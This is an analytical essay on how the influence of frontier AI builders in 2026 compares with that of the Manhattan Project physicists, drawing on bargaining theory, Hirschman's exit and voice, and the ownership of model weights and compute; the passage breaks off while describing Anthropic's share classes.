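# How private AI developers differ from Manhattan Project scientists, and what the differences mean for their influence

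## The Manhattan Project scientists as a precedent for AI developers

The Manhattan Project was the United States government's secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. It began in 1942 under an Army general, Leslie Groves, and produced two working types of bomb within three years. American aircraft dropped one type on Hiroshima and the other on Nagasaki in August 1945. The project cost about $2 billion (some $30 billion in 2019 dollars), and more than half of that went on separating one form of uranium from another. At its peak, it employed a thousandth of the American population, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

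Scientists made up a small part of that workforce. Several of the best known had left Europe as fascism spread: Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, his fellow Hungarians Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, and the Italian Enrico Fermi. Arthur Compton led the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which specialised in reactors. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, and James Conant, a chemist, ranked above them and ran the government's wartime research agency. Both had become administrators years earlier and had far more say over policy than the physicists did.

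In 2026 a handful of companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Governments build very little of this technology. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero 2024) reports that firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. The term "AI builders" loosely covers three parties: the researchers who do the technical work, the executives who direct it, and the companies that own the result. The physicists of 1945 correspond to the researchers. Bush and Conant somewhat resemble the executives, although they worked for the state.

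### The argument from precedent

Some people take jobs in frontier AI because they want a say in how governments regulate it, and the physicists are an obvious precedent for them. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who build a powerful technology gain access to the people who govern it.
2. The physicists had such access, and it changed policy.
3. AI builders resemble the physicists in whatever produced that access.
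4. So building AI is a way to influence its governance.

Spicker, a blogger trained in physics, makes nearly the whole argument in a 2026 post about Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses of its models. He writes that the physicists should have taken the ethics of the bomb as seriously as the physics from the start. They should have used the authority that came from understanding the weapon to press for rules that did not yet exist, rather than refuse the work, which would have meant "ceding the possibility of influencing it". He wants AI researchers to do the same now. But he concedes that the scientists' wartime protests failed, and says he is less sure than he once was that it was better to have principled scientists involved than not.

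An article on Portside makes the weaker claim that the people behind revolutionary advances have both the expertise and the moral duty to help society deal with the dangers. That may well be right, but a duty to speak isn't evidence that anyone will listen, and the argument above depends on people listening.

### What the scientists tried, 1939 to 1954

- **August 1939:** Szilard drafts, and Albert Einstein signs, a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany may be working on an atomic bomb.
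- **Spring 1940:** Szilard threatens, through Einstein, to publish how a chain reaction works unless promised research money arrives.
- **1941:** Roosevelt reserves nuclear policy for a small group of officials, and Bush tells the scientists to keep out of it.
- **1944:** Bohr, the Danish physicist, urges Winston Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb.
- **1944:** Fermi, Compton and other project scientists set out the implications of nuclear energy in the Jeffries Report.
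- **March 1945:** Szilard writes a memorandum for Roosevelt on the bomb's long-range consequences; Roosevelt dies in April without seeing it.
- **May 1945:** Szilard takes his case to James F. Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State.
- **11 June 1945:** A committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck completes a report against a surprise attack on Japan.
- **16 June 1945:** Four physicists on an official panel advise that they see no acceptable alternative to military use.
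- **17 July 1945:** Szilard and 69 others petition President Harry Truman.
- **August 1946:** Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, after scientists campaign for civilian control.
- **1947:** Szilard publishes a "Letter to Stalin" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.
- **October 1949:** The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers oppose a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb.
- **1954:** The Commission revokes Oppenheimer's security clearance.

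### Did access change policy?

This record supports the first premise fairly well. Physicists did reach presidents and prime ministers, but those who did so most easily relied on fame they had won before the project existed. Einstein had no post on the project. Szilard, who had been there from the beginning, needed Einstein's signature in 1939, and in 1945 he had to go through Truman's old associates in Kansas City to get an appointment at the White House.

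The second premise is weaker, even in its most famous example, the 1939 letter to Roosevelt. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes what followed. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, a longtime federal bureaucrat, which authorised $6,000 and took months to pay it. Its Army member argued that a new weapon could be judged only after two wars, and that morale won wars in any case. Large-scale work began only after a British report in 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible.

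Accounts differ on how much credit scientists deserve for that turn. Ord gives much of it to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, who flew over to find out why the Americans had not replied and discovered that Briggs had filed the report away. Oliphant told the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and both men lobbied in Washington. According to Palladium, the lobbying had little effect. Bush told Lawrence to use the internal procedure or stay out, disregarded an unofficial copy of the British report, and went to Roosevelt only when the official one reached him. Both accounts could be right if the lobbying made officials more receptive and the official report then prompted the decision. Either way, the physicists were urging the government to build a weapon in wartime, which is about the easiest thing for a scientist to persuade a state to do.

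In 1940, by contrast, the scientists used a threat. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Einstein warned the White House, in a letter Szilard drafted, that Szilard would publish his research if the funds did not come, and Szilard and Fermi soon had their money. The government wanted the scientists to withhold that research, but once they joined a secret military project, they could no longer threaten to publish without breaking the law.

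Roosevelt then deliberately excluded the scientists from policy. When Bush brought him the British findings in 1941, he also mentioned that scientists in Britain advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt chose not to copy this. He gave policy to a group of the Vice President, the Secretary of War, the Army's Chief of Staff, Bush and Conant, and Bush told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about the weapon came from the scientists. If he is right, the precedent is less encouraging, because good thinking evidently did not earn the scientists a role in policy.

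Bohr had better access to political leaders than any other scientist on the project. Only Einstein was a more famous scientist, and Bohr was also a good diplomat. He wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that Moscow might join a system of international control instead of racing to build its own. Churchill rejected this outright. In August 1944, Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed the Allies should approach the Soviets and that he expected Churchill to change his mind. About four weeks later, however, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and secretly agreed to keep the project hidden, continue developing the weapon after the war and put Bohr under surveillance.

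Ord points out that the Allies would have lost little by adopting Bohr's plan, since Soviet spies already had access to the work, but he doubts that anyone can know whether it would have prevented the Cold War. The episode is therefore poor evidence about the merits of the plan, but very good evidence about scientists' access to political leaders.

Szilard tried next. In a memorandum of March 1945, quoted in CERN Courier, he complained that officials thought about the bomb mostly in terms of the present war, when its role in the years afterwards would probably matter far more. After Roosevelt died, the White House sent Szilard to Byrnes in South Carolina. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, warned of an arms race and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes recalled that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policymaking "made an unfavorable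 impression on me". By Szilard's account, Byrnes also said that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars, a concern that expertise in physics could not answer.

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The Chicago scientists were at a disadvantage because they began to organise after officials had already made up their minds. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a secret group that advised the Secretary of War on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Compton briefed the Metallurgical Laboratory's staff on the committee's findings the next day, which set off a flurry of activity.

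The result was the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), now known as the Franck Report. Its seven signatories included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The signatories predicted that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most, because scientists in other countries knew the underlying facts, and that an arms race would follow unless governments agreed on effective international control. According to Wellerstein's summary in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012), they advised against using the bomb on an occupied city and recommended holding a demonstration first. Their central request, according to Vaynman (2005), was that Washington treat the question as one of "long-range national policy".

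The forecast was accurate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and an arms race followed. Yet the committee had opened *The Franck Report* by disclaiming the authority it needed, saying that its members "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. They asked for a hearing because they happened to be aware of a danger unknown to the rest of the country.

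The Interim Committee asked its Scientific Panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Lawrence, whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. The panel considered several proposals and reluctantly concluded that none would work. The *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) did recommend telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used, which went some way towards Bohr's position. But on whether to use the bomb, the physicists with formal access gave advice that matched what officials had already decided. It is therefore hard to tell whether the panel had influence, because we can't observe how the committee would have responded to contrary advice.

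Szilard's petition, his last attempt before Hiroshima, asked Truman to weigh the danger of starting an arms race and not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Seventy people signed, including Szilard, but none at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer told Teller that scientists should leave the matter to the politicians in Washington. Truman did not see the petition before the bombing. Ord writes that it went through Byrnes, who opposed it; according to another account, it stalled in the project's chain of command.

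The signatories faced retaliation. Ord says that the petition encouraged Groves to act against Szilard and to dismiss many of the others who signed. Groves looked for grounds to punish Szilard, and wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser to ask whether Szilard had disclosed secrets to the British. According to the Nuclear Museum, the search failed, and Szilard was unharmed but had little influence on American nuclear policy.

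The physicists disagreed about how to use the bomb, so the government was not ignoring a consensus among them. When the director of the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists in July, 46 per cent favoured a military demonstration in Japan, with full use to follow if Japan did not surrender. Another 26 per cent wanted an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese observers, and 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender with the fewest Allied deaths. The atomic scientists were still divided later, when the political scientist Robert Gilpin found three schools among them. FAS's *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* describes these schools, of which only the "control" school descended from the Franck Report. Because of these divisions, the government could find a physicist to support almost any policy it wanted.

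### Must one be the decision-maker?

In a case study for the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis drew the bleakest conclusion from these events: "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker" (quoted in Langosco 2022, *Linkpost*). On this view, prestige, expertise, good arguments and meetings with presidents are not enough, and Bohr and Szilard failed to get the decisions they wanted despite having all of them.

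Palladium's other example is Bush, who left MIT for Washington in the late 1930s, learned how the city worked and won over Roosevelt's closest aide. In a meeting of less than ten minutes, he then obtained the president's approval for a new research organisation. Bush later agreed with critics who called this a grab for authority by a small group acting outside established channels. Szilard also bypassed those channels, repeatedly but without success. Palladium attributes the difference to Bush's organisation, his people's experience of working in a hierarchy, and his modest aim. He wanted to run weapons development and was generally content to leave the weapons' use to generals and statesmen. That aim considerably limits the comparison, because Bush gained his position partly by not asking for what Szilard wanted, a say in how the weapons were used.

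One reply to Burja and Lerangis is that the scientists' goals were unusually hard to achieve. Bohr asked two wartime leaders to share their most secret weapon with Stalin. International control required great powers to give up some sovereignty, and it failed after 1945 for reasons no scientist could have removed, such as the growing hostility between Washington and Moscow. Experts with no more standing than Bohr have done better when governments' interests were closer to the experts' goals. A common example is the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If this is right, the wartime failures were due more to the difficulty of the task than to the weakness of scientists.

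Langosco is not fully convinced of the stronger thesis. He thinks the evidence supports only a weaker one, that anyone who wants to influence an institution needs to understand it well. The weaker thesis fits the facts better, because the scientists had some successes. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements on graphite that might have helped the German programme. After the war, scientists got civilian control of atomic energy, though not control by scientists. Inkstick argues that the atomic scientists did briefly influence policy at the highest levels.

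Burja and Lerangis's claim also depends heavily on the word "reliably". Hardly anyone influences a government reliably, and a person deciding whether to take a job in AI might settle for a modest chance of influence. They would need to know when the chance is better than that. The physicists had the most influence when they asked for something the state already wanted, or when they controlled something it needed, such as unpublished results. They had the least influence over how the state used a weapon it already owned, and the second premise holds only for cases like that.

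### Do AI builders resemble the physicists?

The argument now depends more on its third premise. AI builders need a better position than the physicists had, since the physicists' access achieved so little on the question they cared about most. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner compares the two groups based on their shared alarm that the science was outrunning society's ability to set limits. He also notes that the Manhattan Project's scientists felt powerless to impose any. This similarity gives no reason to expect AI builders to have influence, so the case for their influence has to rest on the differences between the groups.

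Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, listed five of these in 2019:

- Physicists had worked out the basic science before the project started, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence.
- The bomb was a well-defined engineering problem with an obvious test of success, and there is no agreed test for general intelligence in a machine.
- War and emigration gathered the world's experts in one country under one military goal, while AI researchers are spread across competing businesses.
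- The project had a budget that only a wealthy state could supply, and then probably only in wartime.
- Fear of a Nazi bomb drove everyone on.

The fourth is completely out of date. Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project was anywhere near the Manhattan Project's budget, which was true then. The largest technology companies now each spend more than $30 billion a year on data centres and equipment, in peacetime and with private money. This strengthens the companies' bargaining position because, unlike the physicists, they do not need a government to pay for the work. It helps individual researchers much less, because they still depend on whoever owns the computers.

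The fifth difference is partly out of date. In 2019 it was reasonable to say that concern about AI fell short of the fear of Hitler's bomb. Since then, as Klyman and Piliero note, leading scientists in the field have signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rivalry between the United States and China also creates some of the urgency that fear of Germany once did. The second and third differences still hold, as does the first as a description. But Martin and Halina inferred from the first that a crash programme without settled principles would be a much riskier investment, and that inference looks weaker now that companies have spent several years making the investment and have obtained far more capable models.

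They also found one strong similarity, which counts against the argument from precedent. In both cases, they wrote, technical specialists' views on how to use a technology often have little influence on the people who decide. They suggested the electrical grid as a better comparison than the bomb. Private firms built the grid piecemeal, people disagreed about who should control it, and the state regulated it later, before it could work at large scale.

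The nuclear precedent can be useful despite these differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several uses of the analogy did not require close similarity. Researchers took vocabulary for strategic problems from the nuclear case, cited it as a precedent for ambitious proposals, and used it to identify what would probably fail. This last use draws its lessons from the differences. Her main example is proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. By working out why inspectors would struggle with software, researchers came to see that computing hardware might be easier to monitor.

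Influence can be examined in the same way, though Hatz repeats other scholars' caution that there was only one Manhattan Project and that we cannot directly test what would have happened otherwise. Palladium discusses what might have happened if Szilard had been able to create his own organisation to build the bomb, and whether he would have kept control of it or "simply lost a bigger fight". The executives of AI companies are closer to that imagined Szilard than to the real one, but most of their researchers are not. How long either group's influence lasts depends on who employs the builders and owns their work, how many customers they have, how much of their knowledge is secret, how easily others can replace them, whether the product is ever finished, and how much the public trusts them.

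## What leverage is and what makes it last

Szilard put pressure on the government in 1940 by threatening to publish his research, which would have harmed its interests, whereas the Franck committee tried five years later to sway it with reasons.

Labour economists call this kind of pressure bargaining power. *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, by Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, defines it as the ability to induce an opponent to accept an agreement on one's own terms. A party has more of it when it can impose larger losses on the other side if they fail to agree, and when it can better avoid or absorb its own. A union is strong when a strike would make the employer lose a lot of sales but the strikers lose little pay and few jobs.

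Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by leaving it worse off if there is no agreement. Independence is the ability to refuse a deal without losing much. Someone can have one without the other. A physicist with a secure professorship would have had independence, because he could have turned down a job at Los Alamos and lost little, but he would have had no leverage if the Army could have hired someone just as good. Szilard in 1940 had leverage but little independence, because he badly needed the government's money.

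Expert advice differs from both because it works by changing what officials believe. Officials who ignore good advice may make a mistake, but the adviser does not punish them for it. Public persuasion works on voters or customers, who can then apply pressure that the experts cannot. The scientists' 1946 campaign for civilian control of atomic energy relied partly on public persuasion. Such persuasion can produce leverage, but the public holds it and may lose interest.

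### Exit and voice

Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, restated a distinction he had introduced eight years earlier. People unhappy with an organisation can use voice, complaining while they stay, or exit, taking their work or business elsewhere. An AI researcher uses voice by writing anything from an internal memo to an open letter, and exits by resigning. A company exits a relationship with a state by declining or ending a contract.

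Exit is the usual recommendation to AI researchers. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, advising them to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. But exit puts pressure on an organisation only if it wanted to keep the person who leaves. Hirschman discussed small stateless societies in Brazil and Africa whose members often settled disputes by moving away. He thought that when people left over a quarrel, those who remained were probably glad to see them go. A group that lost members to a better-run neighbour had more reason to improve. If companies behave similarly, a researcher who resigns in protest and leaves the field may help the company, while one who joins a competitor does it some damage. The wartime physicists had no competing American bomb project to join.

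In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman treated exit as generally free, except where loyalty held people back, and voice as taking time, effort and perhaps money. He later wrote that this was reasonable for normal times, but that the American protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had reminded him of its limits. He also thought that easy exit tends to weaken voice, because people who can simply leave have less need to argue. This is a concern for well-paid researchers who can change jobs easily.

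Companies can exit by moving assets abroad, which individuals mostly cannot do. Hirschman noted that European states in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had to deal with a growing class of wealth, such as money, ships and company stock, that could cross borders, unlike land and buildings. He saw parallels with the hopes and fears that multinational corporations aroused in his own time. An AI company could in principle move its models and some of its staff abroad, but not its data centres.

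### A numerical example

A rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 helps show the difference between leverage and independence. It describes how two parties should divide what they gain by agreeing. Each party has an outside option, which is what it gets if the negotiation fails. Under Nash's rule, as given in the lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (2026), the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options.

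Suppose a deal is worth 100 points in total, the builders' outside option is b and the state's is s. If the builders receive x, the state receives 100 − x, and the rule selects the x that makes this product as large as possible:

(x − b) × (100 − x − s)

The product is zero when the builders get only b, and zero again when the state gets only s. Its peak lies exactly halfway between those two points, which gives:

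builders' share = b + (100 − b − s) / 2

Each party, including the state, receives its outside option plus half of what the deal adds. Miklánek, in *Game Theory*, calls this the split-the-difference rule. It applies when each extra point is worth as much to a party as the one before, and it assumes equal bargaining strength. In a variant by Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, each side chooses how tough to be. Toughness raises the risk that talks collapse, and the party more afraid of risk ends up with less.

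The numbers in these three cases are invented and serve only to show how the rule works.

| Case | Builders' outside option | State's outside option | Builders' share | State's share | State's loss if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists before delivery | 5 | 10 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 42.5 |
| Physicists after delivery | 5 | 90 | 7.5 | 92.5 | 2.5 |
| AI company with commercial income | 60 | 35 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 2.5 |

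Before delivery, the state has no bomb and no other team that could build one soon, so the deal adds 85 points and each side gains 42.5. After delivery, the state has the bomb and knows how to make more. The physicists' outside option is still worth 5 points, but the deal now adds only 5, because the state can do nearly as well without them.

The AI company is much better off than the physicists were in either case. It can earn 60 points from other customers, so refusing the state's offer loses it only 2.5 of the 62.5 it would get by accepting. But the company has little leverage over the state, which can get 35 points by buying from the company's rivals and so also loses only 2.5 if the company refuses.

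Suppose the builders, after agreeing on a price, also demand a say in how the state uses the technology, and granting it would leave the state 20 points worse off. Before delivery, the state would still do better to agree, since it would keep 32.5 points rather than the 10 it would get without a deal. In the other two cases, it would walk away.

Under this formula, the side with the better outside option gets better terms, but the larger the sum of the two options, the less either side loses if talks fail. As long as the total stays at 100, more commercial income therefore gets a company a better price but leaves it with less to withhold. A worse alternative for the state would increase the company's leverage. If the company's rivals refused the same work and the state's outside option fell from 35 to 10, the state would lose 15 points instead of 2.5 if talks failed. A company's leverage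 therefore depends heavily on competitors it does not control.

Economists disagree about how to use outside options in this calculation. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) argued that they should affect the deal only if a party would really leave to take one, and its experiment supported this prediction. On that view, equal parties split the 100 points evenly unless one of them has an alternative worth more than 50, in which case it gets just enough to stay. The state's loss from failed talks would then be 40 points before delivery, nothing after delivery, and 5 when it faces the AI company. The numbers change, but the state still has much more to lose before delivery than in the other two cases.

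The choice of fallback also depends on why the parties want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares negotiators who fear that talks will break down with negotiators who are impatient. For impatient negotiators, the relevant fallback is how each side fares during the talks. A company with other customers keeps earning during a long negotiation, whereas a state in a war or an arms race may suffer from every month of delay. In that situation, the third case probably understates the company's leverage.

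### What the example leaves out

The formula describes one negotiation over a fixed sum, but builders and states deal with each other for years. The American government needed physicists again when it wanted a hydrogen bomb. A state that expects to need the builders later may make concessions to keep them willing, and a company may refuse a profitable deal to show future partners that it means what it says. *Bargaining Theory with Applications* (Muthoo, 1999) covers repeated bargaining and commitment tactics, in which a party deliberately makes it hard for itself to back down. A public promise never to allow some use of a model could be one such tactic.

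Threats change the outside options. A state that cannot improve its own outside option may be able to worsen the other side's, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. If the state could cut the AI company's outside option from 60 to 40, the state's share under the formula would rise from 37.5 to 47.5.

Law affects the leverage of both employees and companies. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis explain that American employers may permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands, while Japanese employers may replace them only until the strike ends. American labour law also excludes many professionals and people with even minor supervisory duties. Japanese law covers more people but does not generally protect political strikes. Researchers who stopped work over a military contract would therefore probably have weak legal protection in either country. Companies face a greater difficulty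 because the state they negotiate with also writes the rules.

Public opinion can make a deal less attractive to either side. A company may lose customers if it accepts military work, and a government may lose votes if it punishes a popular company or is lenient with an unpopular one.

### Belfield's analysis of AI researchers

Belfield applied ideas about advice and bargaining to what he called the AI community, which included academics, students and campaigners as well as industry researchers and engineers. He noted that almost all of them were employees. His analysis is therefore about researchers' influence, and it covers companies mainly as the employers that researchers are trying to influence.

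He first treated the community as an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared beliefs, recognised authority on a subject and a common policy aim. Drawing on the political scientist Mai'a Cross, he listed five conditions under which such networks tend to persuade governments:

1. The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
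3. The field has respected data, concerns technical systems, and involves goals that fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts act early, or while officials still treat the matter as technical.
5. They have credibility, and are more united and more certain than their opponents.

The Chicago scientists of 1945 were too late to meet the fourth condition and too divided to meet the fifth. Nuclear experts did better later. According to research Belfield cites, nuclear scientists and strategists played a key role in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. That is encouraging for scientists who want to advise, but it is not evidence that building a weapon gives anyone lasting leverage.

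Belfield thought the AI community met all five conditions in 2020. He expected its access and status to last, but thought its window of influence might shrink as the subject became less new and more partisan.

He then assessed the community's bargaining power using the five factors that Dau-Schmidt and Ellis had applied to unions.

| Factor | What strengthens workers | Belfield's view of AI workers in 2020 |
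|---|---|---|
| Product | The employer cannot stockpile it | Favourable: software services need constant maintenance, and companies that sell to consumers fear bad publicity |
| Technology of production | The work needs rare skills | Favourable: companies cannot easily replace researchers or run on a skeleton staff |
| Economic conditions | Demand is high and replacements are few | Favourable, though more graduates were on the way |
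| Structure of bargaining | A large union faces a small employer | Unfavourable: few workers had unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements |
| Commitment to collective action | Few workers break ranks | Fairly favourable: in a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, against 5 per cent of all technology workers |

Two of these judgements were especially uncertain. Belfield did not know whether the supply of researchers would catch up with demand, and estimates of the existing talent pool differed more than tenfold. He also did not know whether a larger community would stay united once its members no longer all attended the same few conferences.

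Some of the activism he described did put pressure on its targets. In 2018 fifty researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms manufacturer, and KAIST soon said that it would not develop autonomous weapons. The boycott may have changed KAIST's plans, or it may only have prompted KAIST to state them. At Google, employees opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and the company did not renew it. A company with good commercial alternatives can give way like this without losing much. If it loses only 2.5 points by refusing a contract, as in the third case above, even a modest threat from its staff may outweigh the loss. So a company's independence can give its researchers more leverage over it without giving anyone much more leverage over the state.

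Belfield also modelled the American dispute over autonomous weapons as a game with three veto players: employees, AI organisations' management, and the government. A veto player is one who must agree before the status quo can change. In 2020 few prominent American AI organisations were researching such weapons for the government. The government and some managers wanted more of them to do so, but many employees did not. Belfield suggested that managers and officials had thought they were playing a two-player game and were unprepared for a third player. Employees could more easily keep blocking change if they stayed united and the other players' aims remained far apart.

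This model fits refusals better than it fits attempts to get new rules. A veto protects the existing arrangement, so once companies are doing military work, employees who want it to stop need the agreement of the people who started it. Employees also have a veto only if the work requires their consent, and it doesn't if managers can hire willing staff or the government can buy from a company whose staff do not object.

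Later evidence bears most directly on Belfield's forecasts about military work. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, reports signs that large AI companies have taken on more military work and met less resistance from their workers. Belfield had expected employees' views on this work to remain far from those of managers and officials, but he allowed that Pentagon ethics principles might bring the sides closer and that supporters of military cooperation might prove more united than its opponents. On Reis's account, the outcome looks closer to these exceptions than to Belfield's main forecast. The evidence is thin, because Reis wrote a position paper and relied on sources outside academic journals for this point. It also doesn't establish why resistance may have weakened. Researchers may have become easier to replace, or they may have changed their minds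 about military work as competition with China grew.

### Three tests of durability

Google employees who opposed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, saw the weakness of fighting each project as it appeared. Two of them called it "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" in an email that Belfield quotes. For leverage to be durable, it has to pass three tests:

1. **Does it survive delivery?** Builders can withhold work that the other party still needs. Once the state has a working product, they can withhold only repairs, improvements and whatever comes next.
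2. **Does it survive replacement of the builders?** A company may be able to hire other researchers, its board may be able to appoint another executive, and a state may be able to buy from another company. Each of these replacements can leave the other builders' leverage intact.
3. **Does it survive a state's decision to remove it?** A state can classify information, prohibit a refusal, take over property or punish a supplier until it gives in.

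Szilard's threat to publish would have passed the second test, because a dismissed Szilard would still have known how a chain reaction works. It would have failed the first after Hiroshima showed the world that a bomb was possible, because there was then much less reason to give him anything in return for his silence. It failed the third well before that, once secrecy law bound him. Most states have the legal power to do something similar to a supplier, so the third test usually depends on what the state would lose by using that power. Roosevelt's government lost very little by silencing Szilard, who wanted to work on the bomb anyway.

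## Who employs the builders and who owns what they build

Universities and industrial firms employed many of the Manhattan Project physicists, including Oppenheimer, under contracts with the Army. The common contrast between physicists who worked for the government and AI researchers who work for private companies is therefore mostly wrong about the physicists. The government's power over them came largely from ownership. It had paid for the plants and materials, it directed the work, and it owned the bombs.

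### The Army's contractors

| Site | Work | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | University of California |
| Metallurgical Laboratory, Chicago | Reactor research | University of Chicago |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium in reactors | DuPont |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (gaseous diffusion plant) | Separating uranium | Union Carbide |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (electromagnetic plant) | Separating uranium | Tennessee Eastman |

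Groves and Oppenheimer originally planned a military laboratory at Los Alamos, with the scientists in uniform. Two physicists Oppenheimer wanted to recruit, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected that many of their colleagues would not come on those terms. The Army agreed to start with a civilian laboratory and never converted it. The physicists had leverage because the Army could not design a bomb without them, but they used it to settle their working conditions, not to gain a say over the weapon.

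DuPont reluctantly took on Hanford, one of the hardest plants to build in the Manhattan Project, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any claim to patents. Critics had accused the company of profiteering in the First World War, and it did not want to stay in the weapons business after the Second. It left in 1946, and General Electric took over. The change barely affected the government's position, because the government kept the reactors.

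The government also required project scientists to assign it the patent rights to their inventions. Szilard, who had applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, resisted before he signed.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

During the war, the government's ownership rested on contracts and the absence of competitors. The Atomic Energy Act turned that ownership into a legal monopoly held by a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

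Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The Act made the Commission the owner of all fissile material in the United States, including any that private parties might later produce. Only the Commission could own plants that made the material, apart from research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful solely for making fissile material or for atomic weapons, and Congress revoked existing patents of that kind. People who lost property under these rules could claim compensation. Private companies could still mine and sell uranium ore under licence.

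The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's atomic plants, laboratories and materials on 1 January 1947. It kept the contract system, so the University of California and General Electric went on running Los Alamos and Hanford respectively. The scientists who had campaigned for civilian control had changed which officials gave the orders, but they had gained no ownership, and the General Advisory Committee created by the Atomic Energy Act could only advise.

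Congress later loosened the government's nuclear monopoly where it wanted private investment. Amendments in 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, and a 1964 law let them own the fuel, but weapons remained state property. Lawmakers could treat power stations and bombs differently because they are separate objects, even if they need similar materials. But an AI model that writes software for a bank may also help an army choose targets, so nationalizing every militarily useful model would also nationalize much of the civilian industry.

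State ownership was also easy to impose in 1946 because the government had paid for almost everything it claimed, and hardly any private owners stood to lose from it.

### What an AI company holds

An AI company's most valuable possession is its models' weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep their best weights secret and sell access over the internet, so customers usually pay to use a model without getting a copy. The company keeps the revenue, chooses which contracts to accept, and can take the government to court, as Anthropic did in 2026. DuPont could also decline further work, but the government owned Hanford and would have kept it.

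The companies have less control over computing power. Anthropic rents most of what it uses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the registration statement the company published before selling shares to the public, the blogger Zvi puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The commitments he lists include $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the machines. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

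That much cash gives Anthropic considerable independence, but its spending commitments reduce that independence somewhat because the company has to keep growing to pay for them. Because of these commitments, a government could also put pressure on Anthropic through a few suppliers. Google is less exposed to such pressure because it owns many of its own data centres.

All of these assets belong to the company. Researchers who help train a model normally sign over their rights to it when they join, and they cannot lawfully take the weights when they leave. Their legal position is much like that of a physicist on the University of California's payroll. Someone else owns the product, and the fact that the owner is now a company makes little difference to their legal claim on it.

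AI researchers often own shares in the company they work for, unlike the Manhattan Project physicists. A researcher whose shares have made her rich is more independent because she can afford to refuse work or resign. But shares give researchers influence over the company's decisions only if they carry enough votes, and the people who designed these companies have mostly given the votes to others.

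### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares. Only one is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

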